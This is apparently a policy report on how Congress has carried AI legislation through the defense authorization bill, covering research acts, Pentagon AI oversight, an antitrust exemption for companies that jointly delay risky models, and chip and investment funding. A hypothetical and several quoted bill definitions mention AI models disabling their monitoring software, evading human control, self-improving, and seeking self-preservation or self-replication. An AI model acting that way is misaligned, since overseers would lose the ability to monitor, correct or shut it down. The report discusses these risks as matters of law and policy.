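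The wording of the Initiative Act is fairly good evidence against the strong version of the claim. At most, the defense bill may have encouraged the Act's sponsors to talk about it differently. When they introduced the Act, Johnson spoke of the need to "cement our global leadership" in AI, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Introduce National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*. In December she and Lucas said that its passage sent a signal to "both our allies and adversaries". This is weak evidence of a change, because it consists of two press statements made nine months apart, and leadership was a theme of both.

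The defense bill more plausibly affected which institutions took part in the program. H.R. 6216 excluded the Defense Department from its definition of "agency head", which probably helped keep the bill within the Science Committee's jurisdiction. Division E dropped the exclusion, so the Pentagon can also fund the act's AI research institutes. It made coordination with the military and intelligence agencies a purpose of the initiative, and barred the initiative from interfering with intelligence activities or changing how agencies classify information. The House and Senate Armed Services and intelligence committees now receive its reports.

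Even here, the defense bill may not be the only cause. H.R. 6216 had already put the Defense Department, its research agency DARPA and the intelligence director's office on the interagency committee. A stand-alone bill that required agencies to coordinate their AI research would probably have prompted the intelligence agencies to ask for the same protections. The 15 committees that receive the annual report also include Judiciary, Appropriations and House Transportation, and the additions on law enforcement and civil rights fit the Judiciary committees' interests much better than those of Armed Services. A large bill gives many committees a chance to ask for something, so it would be too simple to treat every addition as military influence.

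### The veto

President Trump vetoed the FY2021 act over Section 230 and over its requirement to rename military bases that honored Confederates. The veto had little to do with the size of the defense budget. Towell (2021) found in *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act* that Congress had authorized an amount within 1 percent of the administration's request.

Samp, Phillips and colleagues (2020) described the AI provisions in the 4,517-page bill as the most substantial that Congress had yet approved. The president's veto had little to do with AI, but all of these provisions would have failed with the bill if Congress had not overridden the veto before its term ended on January 3, 2021. The House voted 322 to 87 to override on December 28, 2020, and the Senate voted 81 to 13 on January 1, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the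 Importance of AI* (2021). An override needs two-thirds of those voting, so the House had 49 votes to spare and the Senate 18.

The defense bill thus exposed the Initiative Act to a dispute that a separate AI bill would have avoided, but it also supplied the votes to survive that dispute. Few members would have returned to Washington over the holidays to save a bill about AI research grants, and a separate version probably would not have reached the President that year. The votes are almost no evidence of support for the AI provisions themselves.

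### The Advancing American AI Act

The Advancing American AI Act covers how agencies buy and use AI, while the Initiative Act deals mostly with research. Gary Peters of Michigan and Rob Portman of Ohio, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, introduced it as S. 1353, and the committee approved an amended version three weeks later, in May 2021. According to the history in LegiScan's *Advancing American AI Act* (2021), the committee did not formally report the bill to the Senate until December 19, 2022. The Senate had passed the FY2023 NDAA, which included the AI act, four days earlier.

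The two versions have nearly the same structure. Congress Docket's *Advancing American AI Act* (2021), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists eight sections in the reported bill, and the NDAA version also has eight, sections 7221 to 7228. BillTrack50's (2021) summary of the stand-alone bill describes a pilot program to deploy AI quickly across agencies and broader powers to buy commercial products. The enacted law includes both, along with a requirement that agencies inventory their uses of AI and rules to protect privacy and civil rights when the government buys it. The last section exempts the intelligence agencies.

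The stand-alone bill was meant to "promote United States values and fulfill agency missions", according to the title of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advancing American AI Act* (2023). The enacted purposes are similar. They include competitiveness, modernizing government systems, and civil liberties, but not a foreign threat. Congress placed the act in a part of the NDAA on governmental affairs, the sponsoring committee's subject. Congress seems to have changed the measure little when adding it to the defense bill.

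Some civilian riders are narrowed before they pass. *FY23 NDAA* (Thomas, 2023) notes that the same defense bill included ocean science provisions taken from the BLUE GLOBE Act that were narrower than earlier versions of that act. The Advancing American AI Act may have avoided such cuts because one committee had settled its wording long before and had jurisdiction over most of what it covered. The Initiative Act involved research agencies that answer to several committees, so more people had a reason to ask for changes.

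### What a comparison of texts can miss

Heinrich may have written his 2019 AI bill for the defense bill from the start. It also exists as an amendment to the FY2020 defense bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, which contains the same phrase about economic and national security. This is less likely for H.R. 6216, because a sponsor planning to use a defense bill would have had little reason to exclude the Defense Department.

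The committee published its reported version of the Advancing American AI Act in December 2022, after both chambers had passed the defense bill, so staff could have changed the wording to match that bill. The version the committee approved in May 2021 is therefore a better baseline for comparison.

The official code includes later amendments and provisions from other laws, so someone who compared it with H.R. 6216 could easily attribute these to the defense bill. For example, NIST's section now lets the agency set up testbeds for finding flaws in AI systems, but Congress added that in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The chapter on the AI initiative also contains a veterans' health research program from the Energy Act of 2020.

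A change in wording may also make little difference in practice. NIST would probably have covered the harms that AI systems cause even if its framework had been about risks "to" those systems, because H.R. 6216 also required it to address safety, bias and fairness. And the same wording can produce different results, as the Mansfield Amendment did at the Navy and ARPA.

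## AI safety measures written for the defense bill

Since Congress passed those two civilian AI acts, members have also written AI safety measures specifically for the defense bill. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the FY2026 act, which became law in December 2025. Many promote the use of AI, but several aim to reduce harm from it. Nearly all the safety measures give duties to the Pentagon rather than the companies that build AI.

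| Measure | Stage | Main effect | Duties for civilian developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535, FY2026 | Law | Pentagon must plan for advanced AI | None |
| Section 1533, FY2026 | Law | Pentagon must assess its major AI systems | None directly |
| Section 1513, FY2026 | Law | Pentagon must set security standards for AI | Yes, if they are contractors |
| Section 1061, FY2026 | Law | Pentagon must report waivers of its autonomous weapons policy | None |
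| Autonomous weapons texts, FY2027 | Bills | Pentagon must revise that policy | None |
| AI incident reporting, FY2027 | Bills | Reporting of AI failures within the Pentagon | None |
| Latta and Schiff-Banks amendments, FY2027 | Proposals | AI companies could agree to delay a model | None; they would gain an exemption |

### Planning for artificial general intelligence

Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). The enacted text doesn't define AGI, so the committee can decide how far ahead to look. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), an earlier version of the bill described AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks".

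The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and most of its members are other senior officials. By January 31, 2027, it must send Congress a report with:

- a policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks
- a forecast of the technologies that could lead to AGI, such as AI agents
- an analysis of how these systems would affect military operations
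- a strategy for adopting them that keeps humans making the appropriate decisions and prevents misuse
- an assessment of rival countries' progress toward AGI, with options for countering the threat

The National AI Initiative Act had already directed an outside advisory committee to consider progress toward AGI. Section 1535 goes further by assigning the subject to officials who can change policy, but only for the military. It does not affect what companies may build or sell.

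Congress gave the committee a large job but no dedicated staff or budget, and the committee only has to meet once every three months. If the Pentagon set it up by the April 1, 2026, deadline, the committee might meet three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who may write an acceptable report and leave the difficult disagreements for later. They also note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to make progress on software and autonomous systems, so the design can work if somebody senior cares about it.

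The same act authorized $150 million a year for two years to limit American investment in Chinese technology, but no specific amount for the steering committee.

As of June 30, 2026, no public document showed whether the committee existed. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it, so this isn't evidence that the department missed the deadline, but it makes the committee hard to check on. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days and suggested that it focus on competition with China. The committee will continue until the end of 2027, 11 months after its report is due, but the law requires nothing else from it in that time.

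### Assessing the Pentagon's own models

Section 1533 creates a team, led by the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard method for assessing the AI models the department uses. The method must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department might buy and a process for approving their uses.

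The Pentagon had until June 1, 2026, to form the team, which then has another year to finish the assessment method. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028, about two years after the law passed. Developers release new models several times a year, so the Pentagon could adopt and replace a model before anyone has to assess it under this section.

Congress set no minimum standard of performance, which is defensible because a threshold written into law in 2025 could soon be out of date. Leaving terms such as "ultimate use case-based risk" undefined is harder to defend, since the team is supposed to use that risk to decide how closely to examine each model.

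Oversight of the team is somewhat stronger than oversight of the steering committee. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defense committees (Armed Services and Appropriations) within 30 days of each major milestone, starting with the team's formation. This requirement does not cover the committees that oversee civilian AI research, so they do not automatically learn what the Pentagon finds out about commercial models.

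The biggest weakness is that the definition of a major system depends partly on the number of users, which is a poor guide to how much harm a system could do, especially in a military. The definition covers only systems with at least 500 users a year within the department, and it excludes those used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation. A system that helps 40 analysts choose targets would not count, even though a chatbot that helps 50,000 employees fill in travel forms would. The team's method may still apply to smaller systems, but the text is unclear on this point, and the deadline for assessments does not cover them.

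Section 1533 sets no requirements for how civilian developers build or test their products. It could still influence them if the Pentagon asks every seller for the same safety documentation, since a company might then prepare it for other customers too. But the Pentagon may settle its purchasing process before it has a method for assessing models. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the department 120 days to revise that process so that it can bring in the most advanced models quickly. That period ended in early October, about eight months before the assessment method is due.

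### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, about three weeks after the FY2026 act became law, Hegseth issued a strategy for making the military "AI-first". It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.) The strategy also directs officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war" and creates a Barrier Removal Board to deal with whatever slows AI adoption.

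The argument for speed has some merit, because a military that falls behind may lose people and wars, and some of its approval procedures probably do more to delay useful tools than to catch dangerous ones. But Hegseth decided that the risks of imperfect alignment were acceptable almost 17 months before the deadline for a method of measuring how well the department's models behave.

The strategy can't repeal section 1533 but could weaken it in practice, because Congress left the standards to the department that is following the strategy. The team could write a method that meets every legal requirement but that almost any model would pass. Kraus also thinks the result might be less concerned with safety than the statute suggests.

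Section 1513 raises the same problem, and it comes closer than any other FY2026 measure to binding civilian developers. It requires the Pentagon to write cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that cover threats such as disloyal employees, tampering, and "data poisoning" (corrupting the data a model learns from). The department must then change its purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors who develop, deploy, store or host AI follow the standards, but developers with no Pentagon work don't have to.

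Congress told the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. Hegseth's strategy had already favored speed. Still, these standards are more likely to be put into practice than the ethical principles in section 1533, because Hegseth includes using AI "securely" in his definition of responsible AI. He and Congress agree at least on protecting models from attackers, though they agree less on how much the department should worry about the models' own behavior.

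### Autonomous weapons and incident reports

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is an internal document, Directive 3000.09. It requires weapon designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can assess a situation and deploy a weapon that then selects targets without a person approving every shot. Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before development, and senior officials must approve it again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

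Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The section doesn't limit when the Pentagon can grant a waiver or how long one can last. It also doesn't require a second notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

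The section adds to two earlier requirements. The FY2024 act required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed the directive, and the FY2025 act required annual reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Passing a bill every year has the advantage that Congress can ask for one piece of information, see what is still missing and ask for more.

Both chambers' FY2027 bills would go further. The House committee's text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, and would require procedures for identifying who may authorize, supervise and stop each use of force. The Senate committee's text is much more detailed and would put minimum standards into law. It keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgment but does not address waivers, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still grant them. Trump's memorandum of June 5 had already given Hegseth 90 days to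 update the directive, so the department may have a new policy before Congress finishes work on either bill.

The Senate committee's bill would also create a combatant command for autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The senators evidently want the military to use these weapons more, and under more rules.

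In July the House adopted an amendment by André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, as part of a package approved by voice vote, according to the House Republican cloakroom. It would require the Pentagon to publish summaries of its twice-yearly reports on autonomous and AI-enabled systems "to the maximum extent practicable". That qualification gives officials wide discretion, but the summaries would be public, while information from most of the other oversight described here goes only to congressional committees.

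All these weapons measures apply only to the military, which is reasonable because the military is what needs regulating and the Armed Services committees know the subject. The same limit matters more in the FY2027 provisions on AI incidents, which deal with reporting AI failures and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, because the Pentagon buys many of the same models as everyone else. If a model deleted records at an Army depot, officials could report it and warn other units, but the program would not require anyone to report the same failure at a hospital, even though the Pentagon would probably want to know about it.

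### Letting AI companies agree to slow down

One FY2027 proposal is aimed at civilian developers. Suppose three AI companies find that their newest models can switch off the software that monitors them. Each company wants to wait six months before releasing its model but fears losing customers to the other two. They could agree to wait, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and having a good reason might not protect them in court.

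Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an exemption for such agreements in an amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives published on June 18, 2026. On July 13, Banks and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, filed a very similar Senate amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Both would let companies share information and help each other with AI security risks, and coordinate on delaying or limiting the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI.

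To use the exemption for a delay, the three companies would first send the Attorney General a written notice describing the risk and the limits they planned to adopt. Latta's version also requires notice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency. The companies would not need to wait for approval.

If a customer or competitor sued the companies, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk. At most an "insubstantial part" of what they shared could serve another purpose. Proving that they acted only to reduce the risk could be hard, since a joint delay also temporarily relieves each company of expensive competition.

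The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop the agreement. Under both texts, the exemption ends if the Attorney General "determines" that the companies are acting in bad faith or are unreasonably anticompetitive. In Latta's version, the FTC has this power too. The exemption would therefore protect companies mainly from private lawsuits, and only while the government did not object.

Both amendments state that they do not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market, but this limit applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to delays. The drafters may have thought the limit would conflict with allowing delays, because an agreement to hold back a product has some of the same effects as those practices. Neither amendment sets a maximum length for a delay. The notices would be exempt from public records law, so the public might not find out that the companies had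 agreed to a delay.

### What counts as a security risk

The exemption applies only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", which both amendments define in six parts. In simplified form, it is the potential for AI to:

1. substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
2. disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause people to lose control of it, with serious effects
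3. substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, contain or shut down the AI
4. improve AI capabilities autonomously, in a way that creates a reasonable risk of any of the harms above
5. be stolen, developed or used by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that seriously threatens national security
6. be vulnerable to unauthorized access that could lead to the first four harms or that benefits one of those countries

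Only the fifth part always requires a foreign government. The third part covers loss of human control, including through "deceptive" or "evasive" activity involving the AI, and the fourth covers self-improvement. Both could apply to an accident at an American company with no foreign involvement. The three companies in the example could rely on the third part.

Other members also tried to address loss of control in the FY2027 bill. Sherman (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a nonbinding statement that the government should work with AI companies on research to control "self-preservation" and "self-replication" in AI. In a second amendment, Sherman proposed expanding one of the bill's definitions to include AI that could cause a widespread loss of human control. Members evidently now think such subjects belong in a defense bill.

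The definition omits many civilian harms, including discrimination in hiring or lending, ordinary fraud, invasions of privacy, bad medical advice and the harmful effects of chatbots on children. The exemption wouldn't protect two companies that agreed to hold back an AI companion because it encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves.

The omission is less of a fault in an exemption than it would be in a law that imposed duties such as testing. Every harm added to the list would give companies another reason to agree not to compete, and they could cite "bias" or "bad advice" to justify delaying almost any model.

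Between June and July, the sponsors changed how they presented the idea more than its content. Latta called his amendment "Collaboration on frontier model risks", and the senators called theirs "Collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks", but the six risks were essentially the same. On July 23, Banks and Schiff introduced the idea as a separate bill. Senator Jim Banks' announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill as a way to fight Chinese espionage, although its summary still includes loss of operational control as a risk.

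The announcement quotes 16 supporters, including Google, the Heritage Foundation and several AI safety groups. Only four mention loss of control or self-improvement, while most mention theft or foreign adversaries. Neither the senators nor the supporters mention agreements to delay a model, which would be the most unusual thing the July 13 amendment allowed.

The senators stressed China most when they introduced the idea outside the defense bill, so it is hard to attribute the security framing to the bill. The July 13 amendment refers to "non-Federal entities described in section 3", although the amendment is only one section. The text probably began as a separate bill, and somebody forgot to change the reference. The sponsors seem to have stressed China because it attracts support from people who wouldn't back an effort to slow AI down.

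### What happened to the exemption

The Senate ordered the Schiff-Banks amendment "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote and did not reject it. Senate Democrats then blocked the whole defense bill that month. According to Gold, senators had at one point earlier in the year secured a narrow exemption in the bill. No version had become law through the NDAA by December 3.

The exemption looks unlikely to pass because the Trump administration seems skeptical of it. In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump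 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies were asking for a broad exemption, so this criticism may not apply to the narrower amendments.

The accusation doesn't fit a simple delay very well, because companies outside the agreement get time to catch up if the leading companies hold back their models. The accusation is more convincing as a warning about what else competitors might agree on once they can meet and discuss their plans. An exemption that the Attorney General can withdraw would also be of little use to companies whose request the administration has already dismissed.

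### A legal basis for the AI testing center

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the second Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Neither needed a new law. An administration could therefore also end the center's role without one, as it could with the department's satellite tracking system, and the center's supporters have wanted Congress to establish it by statute.

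In 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill to create a center for evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The bill would have amended the National AI Initiative Act. Companies and advocacy groups pressed Congress to authorize the institute before the end of that year, but the FY2025 NDAA did not include it.

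The FY2025 act did put a different center into law, the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. The FY2026 act directed the NSA center to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists that task among the act's AI provisions but lists no provision for the Commerce center.

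Congress gave a permanent basis to the center that protects AI from attackers, but not to the Commerce center that tests whether AI itself is dangerous. This is the best evidence here that the defense bill favors security over safety. Part of the reason is procedural, since the annual intelligence bill usually passes with the NDAA, while the civilian committees must agree to any provision for the Commerce center.

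But the Commerce center's work narrowed without a defense bill. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A stand-alone law written today might well give the center the same priorities.

The civilian committees have kept working on AI. In June 2026 the House Science Committee considered a group of AI bills, according to the committee's Republicans. One concerned a shared computing resource for researchers, which still needed its own law more than five years after the FY2021 act had only asked a task force to plan it.

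### Is the defense bill a workable route for safety law?

The usual argument for using the defense bill, that little else passes, applies well to AI. Kraus writes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has been in the NDAA. Senators spent part of 2026 negotiating a separate AI safety bill, which was the most likely vehicle for action that year. Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that they were still divided in September over how far the bill should go.

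Critics are partly right that this route narrows safety to security. The FY2026 measures mostly protect the armed forces from unreliable AI, or protect AI from foreign theft. They do very little for someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system. But the range of risks is wider than "security" might suggest, since section 1535 covers AGI and the antitrust amendments cover loss of control and self-improvement. Many AI safety researchers worry about these risks most.

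The more serious limitation is that no measure in the table requires a civilian developer without a Pentagon contract to test a model, report an accident or let an outsider inspect its work. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have introduced a separate bill that would require large AI developers to have independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill isn't law, but it would do more about civilian AI than all the FY2026 sections together.

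Congress can regulate private companies through a defense bill. The FY2026 act restricts American investment in Chinese technology, and the three chip bills in the Senate's FY2027 package would impose real costs on American companies. Congress has therefore probably not imposed similar duties on AI developers because members can't agree on them. An audit requirement would need the consent of the civilian committees, and industry and the White House could oppose it as easily in the NDAA as outside it.

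There was little sign in 2026 that modest defense measures had satisfied Congress and reduced the pressure for civilian rules. After the FY2026 act passed, senators negotiated over a safety bill, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced theirs.

The defense bill works best for rules about the government's own AI. Congress could fix the 500-user threshold with a short amendment in next year's bill, and the Armed Services committees could write it without anyone else's permission. They could also require the Pentagon to confirm publicly that the steering committee exists.

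## Budgets and economic studies

Rules for the Pentagon's AI take little more than staff time, but chip factories and research grants need Congress to appropriate money. Congress authorized funding for the chip industry and for civilian AI research in the same defense act. It appropriated tens of billions of dollars for the chip industry 19 months later, but has provided only part of the amount authorized for AI research.

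### The CHIPS for America Act before it had money

The CHIPS for America Act, Title XCIX of the FY2021 NDAA, let the Secretary of Commerce give companies grants, loans and loan guarantees to build chip factories in the United States. The limit was $3 billion per project unless the President certified that a larger sum was necessary. The act also authorized a national semiconductor research center, a program on packaging (enclosing and connecting finished chips) and a Pentagon network for turning laboratory designs into prototypes.

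Its supporters worried about dependence on East Asia. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023) reports that the American share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 36 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2020. Only Samsung of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan could make the most advanced processors.

The defense act did not fund any of these programs. CSIS's *The CHIPS for America Act* reports that Congress still had not agreed on funding more than a year later, although both parties wanted more chips made in the United States. The Senate passed a bill with the funding in June 2021, but for some time no House bill included it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors, CHIPS for America, and Appropriations*.

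A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The Senate voted on the funding that month, five months after the defense act became law, so companies probably paid more attention to the appropriation than to the authorization. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, however, reportedly held back its construction plans for a New York factory until the funding law passed.

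### What Congress supplied in 2022

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022. Its first division supplied $52.7 billion, which Sargent and colleagues break down as follows:

| Agency | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | $39.0 billion | Incentives for factories |
| Commerce | $11.0 billion | Chip research and development |
| Defense | $2.0 billion | Research network and military needs |
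| State | $0.5 billion | Work with allies on supply chains and telecommunications |
| NSF | $0.2 billion | Training workers |

Companies also got a tax credit worth 25 percent of their investment in chip factories, and Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in 2025. The Congressional Budget Office expected the original credit to cost $24.5 billion by fiscal 2027.

Congress designated the $52.7 billion for chip programs as emergency spending and approved most of it in advance for several years. The programs therefore did not have to compete with others in each year's spending bills.

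The 2022 act could have both created and funded the programs, so the NDAA was not strictly necessary. But the NDAA gave Congress a design that both chambers had already accepted, which may have saved time. The pandemic chip shortage, which forced carmakers to cut production, probably did more to get the funding passed.

A company that takes an award can't expand production of chips more advanced than the 28-nanometer generation in China or certain other countries for ten years, even with its own funds. It also can't spend the award on dividends or share buybacks. Recipients of more than $150 million must share part of any unusually high profits with the government. The Commerce Department also required applicants for awards of that size to plan child care for their employees, because it considered this necessary to recruit enough workers.

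Only the restriction on expansion abroad is plainly about foreign rivals. Congress put the program in a defense bill and justified it partly by national security, but the program came to include a civilian agency's ideas about child care.

By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, for 40 projects. Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements but no final award as of June 2026. Fiscal 2026 was the last year of incentive money under the 2022 act, and the tax credit covers only projects that begin construction before the end of 2026. After that, further support for the industry will require new funding from Congress.

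### The Pentagon's part of the chip money

The Defense Department's own fund under the CHIPS Act was $400 million a year for five years, less than 4 percent of the money the act appropriated. Most of it was for the research network now called the Microelectronics Commons. In its budget documents, the department notes that this funding began with the CHIPS Act rather than the annual defense appropriation. Appropriators require a detailed plan each year for spending the fund.

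The Commerce Department also funds Secure Enclave, a program that pays Intel to provide advanced chips for national security uses. The Pentagon was supposed to supply $2.5 billion of the program's $3.5 billion cost but backed out in February 2024, and Congress made Commerce pay for all of it. Commerce then scrapped a planned program for commercial research and development, according to Fortune (2024). If all of Secure Enclave counts as military, the defense share of the $52.7 billion rises to $5.5 billion, or slightly more than a tenth.

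A security program therefore displaced a civilian one. This happened through the appropriations process and had nothing to do with the NDAA. The Pentagon had already refused to spend its own money on chips it said it needed.

### What civilian AI programs received

The National AI Initiative Act authorized about $6.3 billion for NSF, the Energy Department and NIST over fiscal years 2021 to 2025. The amounts rose each year by 5 percent for NSF, 7 percent for Energy and 10 percent for NIST. Appropriators don't give the initiative its own budget line, so the authorized amounts can best be compared with what agencies report for AI or what appropriators direct them to spend on it.

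| Agency | Authorized, FY2021–25 | Authorized for a single year | Supplied for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $4.80 billion | $957 million (FY2023) | Roughly $650–700 million (FY2023) |
| Energy | $1.15 billion | $229 million (FY2023) | At least $135 million (FY2023) |
| NIST | $391 million | $94 million (FY2025) | About $55 million (FY2026) |

The comparison is rough. The Energy figure is a minimum that appropriators set for AI in the department's science office, so the true total may be higher. NSF's figure includes AI research that it would have funded without the act, since it was already spending around $500 million a year on it in 2020. The increase in spending after the act is much smaller than the figures in the table, and even that is hard to attribute to the act because interest in AI was growing generally.

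NIST's $55 million for fiscal 2026 includes up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Even the full $10 million is very little for testing the most advanced models, and is less than 7 percent of what Congress authorized per year for screening investments abroad.

The gap is even larger for the research computing resource. In January 2023 the task force that the Initiative Act created proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. NSF opened a pilot a year later, with computing power donated by companies and other agencies, and requested $30 million for it in fiscal 2025. The donations help, but a program that depends on voluntary contributions from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft is a weak substitute for the public resource the task force proposed.

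These shortfalls would probably have happened without the defense bill. The stand-alone version of the Initiative Act authorized the same sums, and Congress also appropriates less than it authorizes in science laws that pass by other routes. The second division of the CHIPS and Science Act set higher budget targets for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's science office. In November 2022, months after the act passed, the Senate's draft spending bills were 11 percent short of those targets and the House's were 15 percent short, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress May Miss CHIPS And Science Research Targets by Billions This December* (2022). In fiscal 2024, NSF had $9.06 billion, 42 percent less than the authorized $15.65 billion.

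### Screening American investment in China

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the FY2026 NDAA, limits what Americans may invest in certain foreign technology companies. It authorizes $150 million a year. Kraus calculates that this is about nine times what the Treasury Department requested in early 2024 to set up such a program, which implies a request of around $17 million.

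Treasury already had a smaller program under a 2023 executive order by Biden, covering semiconductors, quantum computing and AI in China. The new act gives the program a basis in law and extends it to more technologies, including hypersonic systems, and to more countries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

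On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed rules to carry out the outbound investment law. Investors would have to notify the department of some transactions and could not make others. The existing rules cover AI systems only if developers trained them with more than a set amount of computing power or intended them for sensitive uses. The proposal would instead bar American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). It would exempt investments of $50,000 or less and many financial investments, such as stock purchases. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) gives the public until December 7 to comment.

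The $150 million is a ceiling, like the sums for AI research, but an investment ban depends much less on appropriations than a research program does. A program that gets 60 percent of its authorized budget does perhaps 60 percent of the research. Investors and their lawyers bear most of the cost of obeying the ban, and Treasury wrote its proposal within about ten months of the act. The ban binds companies even if the office that enforces it is short of staff, although enforcement would suffer because Treasury has to find the deals that nobody reports.

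This makes restrictions on foreign rivals better suited to an authorization bill than research programs are. It also means that comparing measures by their funding can understate the effect of security measures.

### Government ownership of companies

The 2026 dispute over ownership stakes began with spending that Congress had not clearly authorized. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's chip subsidies into a 9.9 percent stake in the company. The government agreed to release $8.9 billion, with $5.7 billion from Intel's factory award and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program. According to the Congressional Research Service, the deal freed Intel from the project milestones in its original contract. Congress had supplied the money to get factories built, and the administration gave up its main means of keeping construction on schedule. Intel warned investors that the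 courts, Congress or a later administration could undo the arrangement.

The Pentagon has bought stakes in companies too. In July 2025 it agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which mines and processes rare earths in California. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) argues that the department has never stated a legal basis for its stakes and that the likely ones are inadequate.

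The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which is lending to the satellite-tracking company LeoLabs, mainly has authority to provide loans, loan guarantees and technical help. *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Congress had declined to pass proposals to let the office buy shares, and that a person familiar with the process described this as a sign that the office lacks that power. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress fails to pass proposals for many reasons.

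The Senate committee's FY2027 defense bill would give the office that power, with limits. It authorizes $250 million for a new equity account, which appropriators would still have to fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026). The office could use the account only for batteries and for critical minerals, materials and chemicals. It could provide at most 40 percent of the equity investment in a company and $500 million in total, and the Pentagon could not own more than half of any company, according to a critical commentary from the Cato Institute (2026). The defense secretary would have to review conflicts of interest before spending anything, and the Pentagon could no longer buy shares with its fund for the defense industrial base, according to Washington Technology's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership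 stakes in private companies* (2026).

A coalition that includes the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive group Demand Progress wants the negotiators to entirely drop the plan to codify government ownership of equity stakes. In its November letter, which appears in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes* (2026), the coalition argues that Congress normally decides every year whether a program still deserves money, but has little control over an investment once the government has bought shares in a company. When the Pentagon later asks for money to buy that company's products, the coalition argues, members will have to guess whether the military needs the products or the department is protecting its investment.

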